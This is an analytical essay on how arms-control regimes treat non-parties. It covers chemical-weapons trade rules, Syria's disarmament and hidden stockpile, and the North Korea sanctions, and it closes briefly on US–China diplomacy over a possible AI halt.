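The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not protect states that had not joined it, because its parties promised only one another not to use chemical or biological weapons in war. Many parties, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, formally reserved the right to use such weapons against non-parties, or against an enemy that used them first. The Protocol also did not ban making or storing the weapons.

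Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s exposed a different weakness, because both Iraq and its main victim, Iran, were parties. Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and soon added nerve agents. In March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of people. UN investigators repeatedly confirmed that Iranian troops had been gassed, but the Security Council imposed no penalty, and neither superpower wanted Iran to win the war. Iraq had bought many of its ingredients from Western firms, and in 1985 a number of exporting countries responded by forming the Australia Group to coordinate their export controls.

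The United States and the Soviet Union had by far the largest stocks of chemical weapons, roughly 30,000 and 40,000 tonnes. On 1 June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop production and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. They also agreed that each country would cut its stock to 500 tonnes within eight years of a worldwide treaty taking effect, and would destroy the rest only after a conference had decided that enough countries had joined.

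The 500-tonne reserve was insurance against states that did not join the treaty. Other governments objected that the plan would create a privileged group of owners, as the NPT had done, and in May 1991 Bush gave up the reserve. The 1990 agreement never took effect, because the two sides did not settle how to inspect each other and the worldwide treaty, the CWC, superseded it. The CWC opened for signature in January 1993 and requires every party to destroy all its chemical weapons. India and Pakistan, which had rejected the NPT as discriminatory, both joined, and India declared a stockpile that it had denied having.

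### Trade with outsiders

The CWC sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the rules for each schedule. Both work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention.

| Schedule | Peaceful use | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
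|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | None since the treaty took effect on 29 April 1997 |
| 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | Exports only with end-use certificates at first; no imports or exports since 29 April 2000 |
| 3 | Often in large commercial quantities | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | Exports allowed with end-use certificates |

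The importing country's government must state in an end-use certificate that buyers will use the chemical only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. It must also list the types and quantities of chemicals, their intended uses, and the users' names and addresses. The Schedule 2 ban exempts weak mixtures and goods packaged for retail sale. The treaty required members to consider after five years whether Schedule 3 exports needed stricter rules, but members have never banned these exports.

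### Whether the trade rules brought states in

The trade rules clearly mattered in one country, the United States. Its chemical industry had helped to write the treaty and lobbied for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC* points out that American companies would face the restrictions meant for outsiders if the Senate refused to approve the CWC. The manufacturers' association estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk. On 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, which the Stimson Center, an American research institute, calls a "seemingly comfortable margin". But the United States had sponsored the treaty, so the threat of lost trade helped to overcome opposition at home and did not have to change a hostile government's mind.

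Membership grew quickly. According to the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy, Hungary provided the last of the 65 ratifications the treaty needed in late 1996, and 22 more countries ratified before it took effect. The treaty had 87 parties in April 1997 and 145 five years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). It has 193 today. Colombia and Malaysia ratified in April 2000, just before the ban on Schedule 2 trade, which suggests that the deadline led some governments to ratify sooner.

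Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with promoting membership, but the timing of ratifications is not enough to separate the measures' effect from other causes. Many of the countries that joined later had small chemical industries and no interest in chemical weapons. The OPCW also campaigned for new members and helped governments write the laws they needed.

The trade rules have not brought in the governments that had strong reasons to stay out. Israel signed in 1993 but has not ratified. Egypt refuses to join while Israel remains outside the NPT. North Korea, which South Korea believes has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, has never signed. (South Sudan, independent since 2011, is also outside.) These governments lose little trade by refusing, because industry does not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large quantities and they can still import the bulk chemicals in Schedule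 3.

Taiwan has a large chemical industry and has promised to follow the convention, but it cannot join because the UN, which keeps the treaty's records, recognises the government in Beijing. The Schedule 2 ban therefore penalises Taiwan for a status it cannot change.

### Why the ozone treaty did better

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions more forcefully. Its parties had to stop importing the main such chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), from outsiders in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, so an outsider risked losing export markets for those products. An outsider that could show it was obeying the limits was exempt, an option the CWC does not offer Taiwan. By September 2009 every UN member had joined.

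The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why governments believed this threat. A trade ban usually hurts the countries that impose it as well as the target, so the target may expect them to back down. With CFCs, however, continued trade would also have hurt the members. If they had cut production and kept buying from outsiders, factories would have moved abroad, the ozone layer would have benefited little, and the members' manufacturers would have lost business. Members had good reason to carry out the ban because it prevented this shift, which economists call leakage.

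The threat also grew stronger with each new member. Suppose a country would pay *c* to give up CFCs and would lose trade worth *t* with each of the treaty's *n* members if it stayed out. Ignoring other costs and benefits, it joins when

*n* × *t* > *c*

If *c* is 12 and *t* is 0.2, the country loses only 8 by staying out of a treaty with 40 members, so it does not join. With 80 members it would lose 16, so it does. A treaty with few members may therefore stay small, while one that passes the tipping point, here 60 members, can keep growing. The Montreal Protocol already had substantial participation when it took effect, because countries using two-thirds of the world's CFCs had to ratify it first.

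Trade threats were only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs at a bearable cost, and in 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay developing countries for the change. China and India joined only after the fund was set up.

By Barrett's reasoning, the CWC's ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members is credible because it costs members almost nothing, but it is too mild to change a determined government's mind. A ban on Schedule 3 trade would hurt non-members much more, but members would also lose real sales, with no leakage to offset the loss.

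### The threat to bomb Syria

Syria had built up chemical weapons since the 1970s, mainly to deter Israel, and trade rules had not led it to give them up. It had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968 but not the CWC. In July 2012, during its civil war, it publicly admitted having chemical weapons and said it would use them only against "external aggression". The next month President Barack Obama warned that moving or using them would change his view of military action. By early December Western intelligence agencies had clear evidence that Syrian units were mixing chemicals for possible use, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Syria Chemical Overview*.

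On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held Damascus suburbs. The United States estimated that the attack killed about 1,400 people. UN inspectors, already in the country to investigate earlier reports, confirmed the use of sarin, but their instructions did not allow them to say who was responsible. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, which denied it.

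The American threat to respond was serious but weaker than it looked. On 29 August the British Parliament voted against taking part in an attack. Two days later Obama asked Congress to authorise limited strikes, with no assurance that it would agree. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Syrian Chemical Weapons Activity, 2012-2022*, the secretary of state, John Kerry, suggested on 9 September that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over all its chemical weapons. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, proposed the same thing later that day, and Syria welcomed the idea on 10 September.

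Kerry and Lavrov announced a plan in Geneva on 14 September. Syria had to declare its whole stockpile within a week and open every site to inspectors, who were to finish their first inspections by November. The stockpile was to be destroyed by the middle of 2014. Syria acceded to the CWC the same day and offered to apply it at once, without the usual thirty-day wait.

The OPCW's executive council adopted a timetable on 27 September, and hours later the Security Council endorsed it unanimously in Resolution 2118. The Security Council said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke the rules. But it did not impose any in advance, so punishing Syria would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

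The Security Council had not authorised the American threat, so Syria could have argued that its accession was void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention. It is not known to have done so, and the argument would not have helped much, because Resolution 2118 bound Syria separately.

### Why Syria agreed

The United States and Russia both got something they wanted. Obama removed a weapon that Syria's enemies or jihadist groups might have captured, and he avoided both a war and a likely defeat in Congress. Russia kept its ally in power and prevented an American attack.

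The plan also did much to solve the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes. Washington still said that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, should leave office, but it tied the threatened strikes to chemical weapons alone. Russia, which had proposed the deal, would object loudly if the United States attacked anyway. Assad could therefore expect compliance to protect him, at least from an attack over chemical weapons. But once the crisis had passed, Russia's protection also made it less risky for him to cheat.

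### Removing 1,300 tonnes

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. By the end of October 2013 it had destroyed or disabled its declared equipment for making and mixing them. Inspectors checked 21 of the 23 sites in person and could not safely reach the other two.

Removing the chemicals during a civil war took longer. Syrian forces drove them to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian ships collected them. Russia and China helped guard the first shipment at sea. Syria missed deadlines in December, February and April, and in February it asked for another hundred days. The OPCW insisted that Syria could move faster. The last 8 per cent of the chemicals left on 23 June 2014.

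An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material at sea, using hot water and other chemicals. Plants in Finland, Britain, Germany and the United States destroyed most of the rest. The OPCW has verified that all the chemicals removed in 2014, and all 27 production facilities Syria declared, have been destroyed.

This was a large achievement that air strikes could hardly have matched, because bombing chemical stores risks releasing their contents. If the stores had still been there in 2014, the Islamic State group might have captured some when it seized large parts of Syria. But the procedure depended on Syria's own list of what it had.

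### Hidden weapons and new attacks

Syria began violating the convention before the shipments were finished. In April 2014 reports emerged of chlorine bombs in Kafr Zita, an opposition-held village. Chlorine has many civilian uses and is on none of the CWC's schedules, so Syria could keep it legally, but the treaty forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon. In May 2015 Reuters reported that inspectors had found traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX at a military site where Syria had declared neither.

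At first the great powers still acted together. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint UN–OPCW team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. In 2016 the team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one mustard gas attack, but the Council did not punish Syria.

On 4 April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Two days later the United States fired cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack had come from. On 12 April Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the attack. On 24 October it vetoed an extension of the mandate of the team investigating chemical attacks in Syria, and two days later the team blamed Syria for Khan Shaykhun. After two more Russian vetoes in November, the team's mandate expired.

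OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had also used sarin at Ltamenah in March 2017, almost three years after the declared stockpile was gone. Syria had therefore either hidden some sarin or started making it again, as al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes.

The 2017 missile strike did not stop the attacks. On 7 April 2018 chlorine killed several dozen people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France struck three chemical weapons sites. The Security Council had not authorised the strikes, and Russia called them a violation of the UN Charter. Britain argued that international law allowed them on humanitarian grounds.

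Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after the strikes. The United States accused Syria of one more chlorine attack in May 2019, and SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, records no new reports of use in 2021. The strikes may have deterred some attacks, but the government also had less need for gas because it had just retaken the rebel suburbs of Damascus and was winning the war.

### Going round the veto

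With the Security Council blocked, Western governments turned to the OPCW, where decisions need a two-thirds majority and no country has a veto. In June 2018 its members gave the organisation its own power to say who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In its first report under that power, in April 2020, the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for the attacks at Ltamenah.

In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind those attacks and all its remaining chemical weapons, and to explain the gaps in its original list. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time a member had lost its rights. The penalty did not change Syria's behaviour, and L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons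 watchdog* (2026) calls it largely symbolic.

The United States and Russia had forced Syria into the treaty together, but they could not agree to enforce it. The United States had wanted Syria's weapons gone, while Russia had mainly wanted to prevent an attack on its ally. The 2013 disarmament plan served both aims. After Russia sent forces to fight for Assad in September 2015, admitting that he was still using chemical weapons would have embarrassed Russia and strengthened the case for removing him. Coe and Vaynman's theory of collusion requires each power to restrain its own allies, and Russia had stopped restraining Syria.

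### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel then bombed several known chemical weapons stores so that, in the words of its foreign minister, they would not "fall into the hands of radicals". The new government of Ahmed al-Sharaa promised to cooperate with the OPCW, whose inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025.

Assad had concealed a great deal. He had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 others may have been involved. Over twelve years the organisation had resolved only seven of 26 questions about Syria's declaration. In 2025 inspectors found a chemical warfare agent in samples from decaying buried barrels, and later samples revealed a second. The Syrian army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from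 a site near Aleppo.

The war with Iran interrupted this work, and the OPCW withdrew its staff on 17 March 2026. A new team, sent in early May, found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several undeclared sites on the northern coast and in central Syria. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said the finds included ingredients for sarin and more than 70 munitions, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some rockets were of the type used in Ghouta and some bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun.

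The find settles much of the argument about whether Assad had hidden weapons, but Russia has not fully accepted it. At the Security Council on 4 June, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself" (UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). France's delegate thought inspectors were only beginning to see how large the hidden programme was.

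Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026) reports that Syria regained its voting rights on 9 July. The 2021 decision required Syria to first complete everything the OPCW had demanded in 2020, and in late May it had not completed any of it. But in November 2025 the member states had allowed the executive council to restore the rights on the basis of progress. The change was sensible because the new government had opened the sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of records, and keeping the penalty would have punished it for Assad's deception.

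In August inspectors verified that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had confirmed destroyed there since 2014. Russia and China praised the progress (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*, 2026). On 24 November the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, told the member states that the bombs came from Assad's undeclared stocks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

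Katoub told *Arms Control Today* in May that he did not expect Syria's declaration ever to be fully accurate (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). One reason he gave was that the Israeli bombing had made it harder to trace what was left of the arsenal.

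## North Korea and the limits of Security Council sanctions

Unlike Syria, which joined a treaty to avoid an American attack, North Korea announced that it had left one, the NPT, and then tested a nuclear weapon. It is the only state to have done so. Between 2006 and 2017 the Security Council unanimously passed nine major sanctions resolutions against it, but its arsenal kept growing.

### From accession to the first test

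North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply power reactors, which never arrived. It took more than six years to accept inspections that the treaty required within 18 months (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). In May 1992 it declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, all from one operation. The IAEA's tests pointed to several operations, and American satellite images showed two undeclared waste stores that North Korea had camouflaged with trees. The agency demanded to see them, and on 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

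The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that the other four permanent members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but China objected. The Council merely called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

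In May 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor so haphazardly that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States considered a military strike and proposed UN sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and found North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, willing to bargain.

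Under the Agreed Framework, signed on 21 October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and its plutonium plant under IAEA supervision. An American-led consortium was to build it two power reactors, and the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy oil in the meantime. The reactors would cost about $4 billion, with South Korea paying more than half. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the waste stores.

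The freeze on plutonium held for eight years. North Korea had been building a larger reactor, due in 1995, that could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year, but it never finished the reactor. If the reactor had run as designed from 1996 to 2002, it would have made enough plutonium for at least 35 warheads.

Both sides fell short of their promises. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002, and by then North Korea had secretly begun trying to enrich uranium. Miller writes in an article for CNAS that the enrichment effort came after the United States had repeatedly delayed promised benefits, including sanctions relief. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment effort. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the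 NPT.

China then hosted talks that came to include the United States, Russia, Japan and South Korea. In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its weapons and return to the treaty. The same month the United States acted against Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, for laundering North Korean money. North Korea refused to disarm while its funds there remained frozen, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

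### Was the withdrawal valid?

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, it said it had to give only one more day's notice, because it had suspended its 1993 notice with one day left. SIPRI likewise describes the 2003 announcement as ending a ten-year "moratorium" on the earlier withdrawal.

Most observers in 2003 thought North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT would take effect on 10 April, three months after it was announced, according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003). But Japan said that month that North Korea was still bound by the treaty because it had not followed the withdrawal procedure, VOA reported.

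In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the lawyer Frederic Kirgis (2003) doubted that short notice was enough to keep a state in the treaty. He read the three months' notice requirement as a promise, not a condition of leaving, so a state harmed by short notice could at most claim reparation. Article X also lets each government decide for itself whether "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea cited American threats, and no procedure existed for testing whether it was sincere.

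Bunn and Rhinelander see a narrower right to withdraw. American and Soviet negotiators based the withdrawal clause on the one in the 1963 test ban treaty but added requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons. Brazil complained that this limited the right to leave, and the Soviet delegate agreed, citing the Council's responsibility for peace. On this reading, the Council can delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it. In 2003 the Council did none of these. China and Russia opposed its involvement, and after a closed meeting on 9 April its president reported only that members were concerned.

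The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea has left it. At their 2005 review conference, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate to one side. According to the International Peace Institute, diplomats preferred this because recognising the exit would force them either to accept that a state may prepare for a bomb as a member and then leave, or to punish it for using a right the treaty gives. Leaving its status unclear also makes it easier for North Korea to return.

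The dispute over whether North Korea has left the NPT affects inspections, because its safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership of the treaty. The dispute has much less effect on the ban on weapons, because five days after North Korea's first nuclear test the Security Council used Chapter VII to order it to abandon its nuclear programme. North Korea must obey that order as a UN member even if it has left the NPT, so its legal duty is clearer than that of most states outside an arms-control agreement.

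### From luxury goods to oil

The early sanctions targeted weapons and the elite. The later ones covered most of North Korea's legal exports, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on North Korea* explains.

| Resolution | Trigger | Main new restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | No trade in heavy weapons or in nuclear and missile goods; no luxury imports |
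| 1874 (June 2009) | Second test | No arms exports; wider powers to inspect cargo |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third test | Limits on bulk cash and banking |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth test and a satellite launch | Compulsory cargo inspections; no aviation fuel |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth test | Annual cap on coal exports; no exports of copper, nickel, silver or zinc |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Two tests of intercontinental missiles | No exports of coal, iron, lead or seafood |
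| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth test | No textile exports; refined oil capped at 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Another intercontinental missile | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels; no exports of food, machinery, electrical goods or wood; workers abroad to return within two years |

Loopholes weakened some of these measures. Resolution 2270 restricted coal exports but exempted sales meant to support people's livelihoods, and China bought more North Korean coal in 2016 than the year before. The Council closed this loophole by capping coal exports in November 2016 and banning them completely the following August.

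The final cap on refined petroleum was severe on paper. Reuters' *South Korea weighs support for tougher sanctions on North* (2017) calls it a ban on nearly 90 per cent of refined petroleum exports to North Korea, while the US Mission to the United Nations' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017) describes a cut of 75 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is relative to the cap set three months earlier, and the 90 per cent figure is relative to actual imports, which Washington put at 4.5 million barrels in 2016. But the Council limited crude oil to 4 million barrels a year, roughly what analysts thought China was already sending.

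The cap also depended on honest reporting. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, sellers had to report their deliveries every thirty days, and all deliveries had to stop once the reported total reached 95 per cent of the limit. Smugglers did not report theirs, so those deliveries did not count toward the total. In 2018 the United States told the Council's sanctions committee that secret deliveries had already broken the cap, but Russia and China asked for more evidence and blocked its request for a halt.

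The bans still sharply reduced legal trade. South Korea's trade promotion agency, KOTRA, estimated that North Korean exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, a drop of more than 90 per cent. Imports fell much less, to about $2.6 billion. These figures rely heavily on Chinese customs data and leave out smuggling, so they overstate the loss of income.

### How the programme survived

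China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and could do the country more harm than all the other enforcers combined, but it has never wanted to use that power fully. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says that China resists pressure that could bring down the government in Pyongyang and send refugees across the border. A collapse could also bring American troops closer to China. North Korea's leaders know that China wants to avoid a collapse, so it is hard for China to make credible threats.

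Tankers transferred oil to North Korean ships at sea, and crews switched off the transponders that report a ship's position. Resolution 2397 described both practices and required states to seize suspected ships that entered their ports. A ship faced little risk of seizure if it stayed out of port or used only the ports of friendly states.

North Korea also raised money through cybertheft, which customs officers could not stop. UN experts investigated 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, in which North Korea may have stolen about $3 billion. The FBI says North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from a single exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, which is more than half of what the country earned from exports in 2016.

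North Korea also earns money from its workers abroad. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that they earned the government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, six years after the deadline for sending them home. The government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. Most work in China, and a growing number work in Russia, where officials disguise some of them as students.

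By the time the Council imposed sanctions, North Korea needed little from abroad to make a bomb. It mined its own uranium and had copied its main reactor from a published British design. In 2004 France proposed that states leaving the NPT should return the nuclear equipment they had imported, but Bunn and Rhinelander found it unclear what North Korea would have had to give up. They expected more from a German proposal that equipment and know-how a state had gained through membership should stay under inspection after it left the treaty, which would have restricted what North Korea could use for weapons.

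### Stopping ships and private traders

On 9 December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean cargo, in the Arabian Sea. The freighter was flying no flag, so the Spanish could legally board it to check its nationality. They found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them, and no law forbade the sale. The United States, which wanted Yemen's help against al-Qaeda, let the ship go two days later.

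In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which countries cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related goods. More than 100 governments now support it. They promise to use the powers they already have, such as searching ships in their own ports and waters or under their own flag, and to consider letting other countries board their ships. The initiative has no treaty or headquarters and gives participants no new legal powers.

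A navy still usually needs permission from the country where a ship is registered to board it on the high seas. The United States made that permission easier to get by signing boarding agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries with large shipping registers. Liberia's agreement treats two hours of silence as consent. But the initiative would not have let anyone keep the *So San*'s missiles, because the sale was legal. China has also stayed out of the initiative, and foreign navies cannot intercept cargo that crosses its land border with North Korea.

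The Security Council later filled part of the gap. Resolution 1718 banned North Korean missile exports, so the same cargo would have been illegal after October 2006. In 2017 the United States proposed authorising force against listed ships on the high seas, but dropped the idea to win Chinese and Russian votes. Resolution 2375 provides for inspections without force. If an inspection is refused, the country whose flag the ship flies must direct it to a port. Surveillance sometimes works without boarding. In 2009 the *Kang Nam 1*, a North Korean freighter suspected of carrying arms to Myanmar, turned back after an American destroyer followed it.

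Resolution 1540 has a much wider reach. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required every state to secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to control their export, and to outlaw attempts by private groups and traders to obtain such weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan must therefore police their own companies and citizens even though they never joined the NPT.

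Resolution 1540 does not prohibit a government's own weapons. It defines a non-state actor as someone acting without a state's lawful authority, so it does not cover an official North Korean arms company. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution after insisting that it would not affect Pakistan's arsenal. The drafters removed a reference to interdiction because China objected. The resolution lets each government decide what counts as "appropriate effective" controls. A committee collects reports from governments, but North Korea has never filed one, and a state that fails to act faces no automatic penalty.

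Some governments also objected that fifteen countries were writing law for everyone else. Most states still reported to the committee, and many adopted new export controls. The rule required them to restrain smugglers and terrorists, whom few governments wanted to protect, and did not restrict their own weapons programmes.

### Russia ends the expert panel

The Security Council's unity on North Korea ended before Russia began buying large quantities of North Korean weapons. In Resolution 2397, the Council had promised to restrict oil supplies to North Korea further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in 2022, but Russia and China vetoed the new limits that May, which they could still do despite the earlier promise.

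Russia's war in Ukraine then gave it a direct interest in breaking the arms embargo. North Korea began sending Russia large amounts of ammunition in 2023. The next year the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty, and North Korea sent more than 10,000 troops to fight for Russia. Western governments estimate that in 2024 Russia received up to nine million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea and supplied it with over a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice the annual cap.

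A panel of experts had reported on such violations since 2009. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, with 13 members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia had wanted the sanctions to have an expiry date. They have none, so Russia could not end them with a veto, and the United States could veto any attempt to lift them. The panel was the easiest part of the system to remove because its mandate had to be renewed every year.

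In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Its job is to monitor and report on how states carry out the UN measures, according to the *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), reproduced by Mr. Sanctions. No Security Council veto can close the team, but China and Russia do not take part, and it relies on its members' intelligence and public sources. Governments accused of violations can therefore dismiss it as partisan more easily than they could a UN panel.

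### The position in late 2026

The sanctions remain legally binding but are poorly enforced. The Council's committee was still updating its blacklist on 13 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports a human rights group's finding that banned coal and mineral exports have recovered via a shipping network that runs through China and Russia.

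Russia now opposes American efforts to restrain North Korea's nuclear programme, and its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the country's denuclearisation a "closed issue" in 2024. China has pushed for relief from the UN measures since 2018 but has not rejected them. In November 2025 it omitted its usual call for a nuclear-free Korean peninsula from a major policy paper on arms control. About 10,000 new North Korean workers arrived in China in the year to January 2026, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team.

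Eleven countries and the European Union reaffirmed their support for the sanctions in October 2026. North Korea replied that pressure would not change its position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

Estimates of the arsenal vary. The South Korean newspaper Metro (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate of about 60 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier. In August President Trump said 57, and the next day South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told lawmakers that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). Ahn's figure is not an official military assessment, since he later said it came from a private research institute, according to IANS's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120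 nuclear weapons* (2026).

### Division or delay?

Great-power division cannot fully explain the failure, because North Korea carried out five of its six nuclear tests after the Council had begun passing unanimous sanctions. Delay explains more of the failure in that period, because the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb, and then left most ordinary trade unrestricted for another ten years.

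But much of the delay came from division within the Council. China kept it from making firm demands in 1993 and 2003, and China's reluctance kept the early sanctions narrow. Members therefore disagreed over how much pressure to apply, even though their votes were unanimous. Division also did harm later, because even if sanctions came too late to prevent a bomb, there was still time to limit the number of bombs. SIPRI estimated that North Korea had only 10 to 20 warheads at the start of 2018.

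It is less certain that earlier and fully united sanctions would have worked. North Korea traded little with the United States, so, given the selection effect, American threats were unlikely to deter it. Its government had also survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people. In 2020 it closed its border to keep out Covid-19, and trade with China fell by about 80 per cent, yet the weapons programme continued. The closure was an imperfect test of a total embargo, because the government chose it and could end it, and still had stolen cryptocurrency and some oil.

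Sanctions did give the enforcing states bargaining power. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, if the United States lifted the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. He did not ask for an end to the arms embargo. Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its other sites and its existing weapons. The offer suggests that the later sanctions hurt North Korea in a way the earlier ones had not, but by then it was willing to give up only part of its programme.

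## How AI proposals would treat countries outside a US–China halt

There is no agreed pause on AI, so the rules for countries outside one are only proposals. The United States and China have so far agreed to little more than talks.

### Where diplomacy stands

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, the two governments set up the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI. The term therefore does not mean that the two governments have singled out systems smarter than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each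 side would have to tell the other.

The presidents met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with its security risks together. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Washington is still trying to withhold chips from China, whereas a joint halt would require the two countries to withhold them from everyone else.

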